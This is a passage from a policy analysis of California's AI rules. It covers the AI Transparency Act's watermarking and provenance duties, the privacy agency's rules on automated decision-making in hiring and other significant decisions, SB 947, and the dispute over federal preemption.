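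In a hypothetical set of 1,000 suspicious images, half are AI-generated. If marks survive on 80 percent of the AI images, a perfect search for marks finds 400 and leaves 600 images, of which 100, or one in six, are AI-generated. If people strip the marks so that they survive on only 30 percent of the AI images, the search finds 150 and leaves 850, of which 350, or about two in five, are AI-generated. A positive result is equally reliable in both cases, but a negative result is much less reassuring when people have a reason to remove marks, as anyone planning a fraud does.

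Marks can also make real content look fake. The committee describes feeding a genuine photograph into a generator and getting it back unchanged except for a watermark. A politician caught on camera could use this method to discredit the evidence. Recording whether the system created or only altered the content should help, if the system gets the distinction right. SB 1000 also exempts "minor modifications" such as cropping and colour changes, although cropping a second person out of a photograph can change its meaning. CITED objected to this exemption.

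### Open models and harms that no label prevents

Removing the user threshold brought small companies into the act, but someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can still switch off the marking. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has done this must end the licence or send a notice within 72 hours. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If it does neither, the provider must report it to the Attorney General. But the provider has no duty to look for such changes, and an anonymous downloader is hard to identify. Websites that host models for download will have their own duties from January 2027, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. This moves some of the burden to parties a regulator can identify.

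Kyle also criticized legislators for justifying the bill with abuses it could not prevent. One was the robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Another was a video call in Hong Kong in which faked colleagues persuaded a finance worker to send thieves about $25 million. Nobody on a live call can stop to upload it to a checking tool. A third was students making fake nude pictures of classmates, and proving that such a picture is fake doesn't undo the harm.

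He is right about all three, except that, as he partly concedes, a unique identifier might help investigators trace a picture when they have no other evidence. The act is better suited to recorded images and clips that circulate for days, because journalists and fact-checkers then have time to examine them. It also doesn't cover text, so it does nothing about AI-written reviews or phishing emails.

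### The supporters' reply, and enforcement

Supporters answer that the hidden marks are only the first part of a larger plan, which Assembly staff describe as labelling AI content as fake, labelling much real content as real, and displaying those labels prominently online. From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and other large platforms with more than two million monthly users must let people inspect this information where they see the content. From 2028, new cameras and phones must be able to record the origin of genuine pictures. Senator Josh Becker concedes in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud. He aims to give people better information and let them decide what to trust.

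The platform duty addresses the biggest practical weakness, which is that few people will leave a feed to check a picture. However, platforms can display only marks that have not been lost or removed. The camera rule could eventually make a missing record more informative, but not for years, because older phones will remain in use.

Washington State enacted the same provenance requirements as California, effective February 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. European rules on marking AI content took effect on the same day as California's, and the chairs of the group that drafted the European code on marking said the California act helped shape it. These overlapping rules strengthen Kemp's argument that companies would have to build the tools anyway.

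Kemp's agency has no part in enforcing the act. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so one continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year. That is very little for Google but would ruin many of the start-ups the act now covers. People harmed by a fake can't sue under the act, but the private right of action in Kemp's road map would let them.

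When the first duties took effect in August, Meta and Google did not respond to questions about whether they were complying, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). SB 1000 then required any lawsuit filed before 30 September to end if the conduct is legal under the new version of the law. That includes any such suit over a company's failure to offer the visible label.

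## California's rules on automated decisions and the dispute over federal preemption

Kemp's agency, the California Privacy Protection Agency, wrote the state's privacy rules on automated decisions, but the work began years before he arrived. When voters approved Proposition 24 in 2020, they instructed the agency to let people opt out of automated decision-making and obtain information about it. The instruction, quoted in a December 2023 agency draft, requires businesses to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The measure left the agency to decide which technology and decisions the rules would cover, and that became the main dispute.

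The California Privacy Protection Agency began formal rulemaking on 22 November 2024. Kemp took over in April 2025, the agency published a much narrower text on 9 May, and the board adopted it on 24 July without further substantive changes. *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* (2025), a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that the vote was unanimous and lists Governor Newsom among those who had given feedback. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains the changes but doesn't separate the board's wishes from those of its staff, so it doesn't show what Kemp himself wanted.

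### Which decisions count

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. It substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. Clicking "approve" is not enough to count as involvement. The reviewer must:

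- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

A business whose reviewers meet this test is not using ADMT, so it owes people no notice, explanation or opt-out under these rules. The test concerns what reviewers know and do, and sets no minimum for how often they disagree with the software. A recruiter who studies every file and still follows the score 99 times in 100 could meet it.

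The rules apply only to "significant decisions", which provide or deny financial services, housing, education, health care or work, and don't include advertising. Decisions about work include hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal.

Jennifer Urban, who chairs the agency's board, describes the CCPA's scope in a personal capacity in *Governing Data* (2026). The law covers a for-profit business if its annual revenue exceeds about $26 million, if it buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or if it earns half its revenue from selling or sharing data. The rules therefore reach far beyond Big Tech, but they usually don't cover small landlords or public universities.

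### One applicant's rights

Suppose that in February 2027 a retail chain uses software to score applications for a supervisor's job and rejects everyone who scores below 60 without anyone reading their files. By the time it collects an applicant's details, the chain must tell her what the software is for, which kinds of personal information affect the score and how it will use the result. It must also describe the alternative process for people who opt out, or name the exception that lets it refuse opt-outs.

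The applicant may well be unable to opt out. The chain can refuse if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers pay and the assignment of work. For any significant decision, a business can offer, instead of an opt-out, an appeal to a person who understands the output and can overturn the result. But the chain chooses which exception to rely on, so the applicant is not guaranteed an appeal.

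If no exception applies and she opts out before the scoring starts, the chain must not score her. If she opts out later, it has 15 business days to stop.

In practice, the chain is the first to judge whether its own software discriminates. If the software discriminates unlawfully, the exception doesn't apply and the chain should have let the applicant opt out, but it doesn't have to show her any test results.

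After the rejection, she can ask how the software processed her information and how the chain used the output. The explanation may include her score, but the rules do not expressly require it, and the chain can withhold trade secrets. She might learn that a two-year employment gap counted against her, and ask the chain to correct the gap if it was an error. She would not necessarily learn how often the software rejected other women.

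Someone who suspects a violation can file a sworn complaint, and the agency must tell them in writing what it has done about it. They can't sue under the CCPA, which limits private lawsuits to certain data breaches, though Kemp's road map would have allowed them to.

Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these requirements, so the agency had no ADMT violations to punish in 2026.

### Risk assessments

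Businesses must also assess the risks before they use ADMT for a significant decision, sell personal data, or use some kinds of automated monitoring on workers and job applicants. The assessment must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits, and for ADMT it must describe the system's logic, assumptions and limitations. The rules list unlawful discrimination only among the examples of harms and safeguards that a business "may" consider. A business can do the assessment itself, whereas AB 1651 would have required an independent assessor.

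A business can leave some of the most useful findings out of its "risk assessment report". It must identify the benefits and negative effects of its system, but the rules do not require it to include either in the report. The report must describe safeguards, so an official could read about a safeguard against bias without learning how much bias the business had found.

The agency won't routinely receive even these reports. By 1 April 2028, businesses must tell it how many assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027 and which activities and categories of data these covered, and an executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the reports, and a business must supply them within 30 days. This avoids the volume of paperwork that Hilliard and colleagues feared under AB 1651, but it gives officials little information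 when they choose whom to investigate.

The duty to assess new systems began on 1 January 2026. For systems already in use, businesses have until the end of 2027.

The rules deal with part of the problem that the Workday case raises. A company that supplies ADMT trained on personal information must share whatever facts it has that its business customers need for their own assessments. This would make it harder for an employer to claim that it doesn't know how its hiring software works, although the rules don't settle who is liable for discrimination.

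### What the agency narrowed

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would have covered far more. The table shows the main differences.

| | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides, with software output as a key factor | Covered | Not covered if the person meets the involvement test |
| Insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Covered | Not covered |
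| Profiling for behavioural advertising | Opt-out without exceptions | No ADMT opt-out |
| Using personal data to train certain ADMT | Opt-out without exceptions | Risk assessment, but no ADMT opt-out |
| Refusing an opt-out in hiring | Requires an evaluation of the software, plus safeguards | Software must work and not unlawfully discriminate |
| Risks to privacy outweigh benefits | Processing banned | Restricting or banning it is the "goal" of the assessment |
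| Sent to the agency | Short version of each assessment | Counts, data categories and a declaration |
| Notice of the right to an explanation after a dismissal or refused loan | Within 15 business days | Not required |

The first change probably matters most for job applicants. Under the draft, the rules would have applied if a recruiter treated a score as a primary factor. An employer can now avoid them by training its recruiters and giving them time and authority. The change is an improvement if recruiters use their own judgement, but it gives employers a loophole if recruiters defer to the score.

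The change to the hiring exception makes it stricter in one way and looser in another. The draft required employers to test their software for discrimination, while the final rules require that the software not discriminate. An employer that tests its software and misses a discriminatory flaw can no longer rely on having done the test. But employers are also no longer required to test, and those that don't are less likely to find a flaw.

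CalChamber (2025) argued that the draft exceeded the agency's legal authority and intruded on the work of the Legislature and the governor. Business commenters also said that a decision isn't automated just because software informs it, as when someone chooses a plumber from a review site's rankings. Their point about the word "automated" is fair, but Proposition 24 also mentioned profiling, which need not involve a final decision, so the agency had some basis for going further than it eventually did.

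Industry's complaint about cost was also partly justified. The draft would have required a grocery chain that tracked shoppers' phones over Wi-Fi to conduct a risk assessment, and any covered business that profiled its own customers for advertising to let them opt out. The agency mostly accepted this complaint in its stated reasons for the changes. It said it wanted to simplify compliance, bring the rules closer to other privacy laws and concentrate "at this time" on the higher-risk uses that involve no human. It added that it might revisit the definitions of ADMT and significant decisions.

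Some commenters still thought the definition of ADMT was too broad, and the California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that the definition was within its authority. Consumer groups complained that the agency had weakened the rules. The agency rejected the objection that deleting the term "artificial intelligence" opened a loophole, replying that the rules cover ADMT whether or not it uses AI. That is right, but it doesn't help someone whom a recruiter rejected based on an AI score.

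### A separate law on firing and discipline

When Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill in 2025, he cited the agency's forthcoming rules. HR Dive reported that the bill would have required employers to warn workers in advance about decision software and to tell those they dismissed or disciplined if software had primarily made the decision. The agency's privacy rules give workers no protection when a suitably informed manager makes the final decision.

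Senator Jerry McNerney tried again with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). Ash Kalra, who wrote AB 1651, was a co-author. Under the bill's two main requirements, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, and a human must oversee and verify the decision when a system assists with it, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). A June version also barred employers from using such systems to infer a worker's protected status, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026).

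SB 947 fills part of the gap, but it may also make the privacy rules apply to fewer decisions. If an employer complies by having a manager properly review each dismissal, it may no longer be using ADMT, in which case the worker has no right to an explanation under the agency's rules. SB 947 also doesn't help rejected job applicants, because it is about firing and discipline.

### Kemp's case against preemption

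Congress could override much of this, and Kemp opposed the ADPPA in 2022 for that reason. In 2024, Congress considered the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), a bipartisan proposal for a national standard. In a blog post that May, Kemp compared California's approach to "agile" software development, in which programmers keep revising a product after release, and APRA to the "waterfall" method, which follows a fixed plan. Later that month, he called APRA's second draft a big gift to data brokers. In another post, he weighed the arguments for and against preemption and proposed a compromise.

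APRA stalled in June 2024, when a House committee cancelled a session on it at the last minute, according to the Townhall opinion column *Federal Privacy Law Should Empower Main Street, Not Trial Lawyers* (2024).

The software comparison is only partly convincing. California's legislators rewrote the AI Transparency Act twice in two years. But voters ordered the rules on automated decisions in November 2020, and businesses need not follow them until January 2027. Six years is too slow to call agile, though Congress has passed nothing comparable.

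As executive director, Kemp speaks for an agency that officially opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. In June 2025 the agency wrote to Congress against a proposed ten-year freeze on enforcing those laws. The Senate rejected the freeze by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, and the agency issued another statement against preemption that November.

The main threat to California's rules in 2026 was the SECURE Data Act, a Republican-led privacy bill. Kemp opposed its preemption of state law in a letter of 27 April, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Opposes ‘Weaker’ Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) reported his view that the bill would cancel existing rights under the CCPA and the Delete Act. The rules on automated decisions depend on the CCPA, so the bill would probably override them too.

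The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) gave two examples of what people would lose. Forty million Californians could no longer use the state's single request to have data brokers delete their data. Businesses would no longer have to honour browser signals that opt people out of the sale of their data, which would affect more than 100 million Americans in California and other states.

Kemp says a federal law "is worth pursuing" if it doesn't remove rights people already have. He planned a trip to Washington in May to lobby lawmakers, including Republicans, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2026). PYMNTS reported that he would ask them to remove the broad preemption language and strengthen the bill's privacy protections. Kemp has a stake in this because he proposed the Delete Act and heads an agency that would lose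 its enforcement powers, but the losses he describes would be real.

### The case for one national standard

The best argument for preemption is that a national law would cover everyone at once, including people outside California. The Washington Examiner op-ed *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act* (2026) points out that nearly half of Americans still have no comprehensive privacy protection, and that small businesses have to guess which state's laws apply to them. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to handle some twenty state laws, so having many different laws may even favour the dominant firms that Kemp wants to contain.

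California's opposition has arguably already deprived other Americans of a good privacy law. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* alleges that the state's officials lobbied against the ADPPA, a strong bill, as it was advancing, and won over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. The example is awkward for Kemp because he took his proposal for impact assessments partly from that bill. If it had passed, people in states with no privacy law might have had some of the protection he was asking for.

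One reply is that Congress could set a minimum and let states go further. That would keep California's rights and extend basic ones to everyone else. But it would not give businesses the single set of rules that supporters of preemption consider essential. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* explains that the bill would stop states from imposing additional or different privacy requirements.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, goes further in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, arguing that weak rules combined with broad preemption are worse than no federal law. That is probably true for Californians, but people in states without a privacy law would gain now from even weak federal rights, and would lose in the long run only if their state would otherwise have passed something better. The case for preemption was therefore stronger for the ADPPA, which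 offered more in exchange, than it is for the SECURE Data Act.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal a state law. In June 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) joined a coalition that urged Congress to reject the SECURE Data Act. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after businesses must start complying with California's rules on automated decisions.
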